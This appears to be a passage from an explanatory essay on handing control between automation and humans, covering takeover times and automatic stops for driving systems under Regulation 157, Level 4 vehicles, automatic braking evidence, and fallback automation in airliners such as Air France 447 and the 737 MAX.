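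At 130 km/h a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at the normal limit then takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres. The regulation requires the system to be able to stop in time without the driver, so a system that cannot drive beyond a particular motorway exit must request a takeover at least 520 metres before it if the car stays at that speed.

Sudden events allow less notice. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer by itself, using its full braking power if necessary. It can also start the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe fault.

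Some drivers need more than ten seconds to resume control. In a simulator study by Neville Stanton and Alexander Eriksson, 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. Under the regulation, the car stops if the driver needs 25 seconds, which avoids a crash caused by the handover. This is the main advantage over Level 2, where a slow driver may have no other protection.

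A driver who responds too early could be in more danger. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* notes that people take in simple sights quickly but need longer to anticipate how events will affect the road ahead. IOTA's *DfT concern over 10-second rule for all-lane keeping systems* (2025) reports that, in the department's research, drivers who had been using a phone took over faster but may not have understood what they needed to do. Once a driver takes over, the car no longer has to perform the automatic stop. To prevent premature takeovers, the regulation requires the car to check that a driver who grips the wheel in response to a request is attentive. But it accepts looking at the road as proof of attention, so the limits of gaze monitoring apply here too.

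### Taking the driver out of the emergency

A Level 4 vehicle does not need a driver to respond within the conditions it is designed for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how manufacturers can get such vehicles approved. They have to show that the vehicle is safe enough without relying on an alert person behind the wheel.

In the Swedish experiments, no drivers hit the obstacle when the car braked by itself, even though they had received no reminders to watch the road. When the car did not brake, more than a quarter of drivers hit the obstacle despite reminders. Volvo's simulations suggested that its factory braking system would have prevented the Uber collision in most variants, and Uber later kept that system on alongside its own. These results depend on the braking system detecting the obstacle. A separate system with different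 sensors is more likely to do so after the main one has missed it.

Stopping also creates risks for other people. In *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests*, the UK government acknowledged that a vehicle stopping in its lane endangers traffic behind it, and proposed requiring drivers to respond to takeover requests. On a quiet road, stopping is usually still better than continuing without control, but it may not be safe for a city when many cars stop at once. When many of Waymo's cars waited for remote assistance during the San Francisco power cut, some blocked emergency vehicles.

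### Which remedies have the best evidence

Automatic braking has the strongest evidence among these remedies because researchers could directly measure whether the car hit something. Regulation 157 also requires an automatic stop, but the requirement doesn't show how reliably cars stop in traffic. Judging that would require field data on stops, including any rear-end crashes.

The trial of varied training measured a meaningful outcome, a safe landing, and had a comparison group, but only 20 pilots took part. The evidence on startle routines is mixed. One trial found both a benefit and a harm, and a simpler version of the routine had no clear effect. Reminders were tested for a month on real roads, but the researchers measured alerts and behaviour rather than crashes avoided. Displays that name the cause of a handover are promising mainly because crews in accidents lacked that information.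 To test these displays properly, researchers would have to surprise two similar groups with the same failure and give only one group the display.

### When the machine cannot stop

Unlike a car, an airliner cannot pull over if its automation fails. A pilot or another system has to keep flying it until it lands, so the closest equivalent to a minimum-risk manoeuvre is a stable flight path that gives the crew more time.

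Air France 447 suggests that automatic fallback could sometimes work. When the BEA simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft held a nearly steady pitch and altitude. Most crews who had lost airspeed readings on earlier flights had recovered safely by staying close to a normal flight path. A system that levelled the wings and held a suitable pitch and thrust after losing airspeed readings might therefore give pilots a few minutes to think. Engineers would have to test it in turbulence and with other faults, because holding a steady pitch could be wrong in a different emergency.

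Some small aircraft can land themselves if the pilot is incapacitated, but an automatic landing depends on instruments that may have failed. On the 737 MAX, where a faulty sensor caused the automation to push the nose down, more automatic control would have helped only if it did not rely on that sensor.

Pilots therefore still need the skill and knowledge to take over, and airlines have more reason than carmakers to invest in varied training. The choice is easier for many AI agents, because they can wait to delete a file or send a payment until someone has had time to check. For a missile crew with a minute to decide, waiting may be as dangerous as firing.
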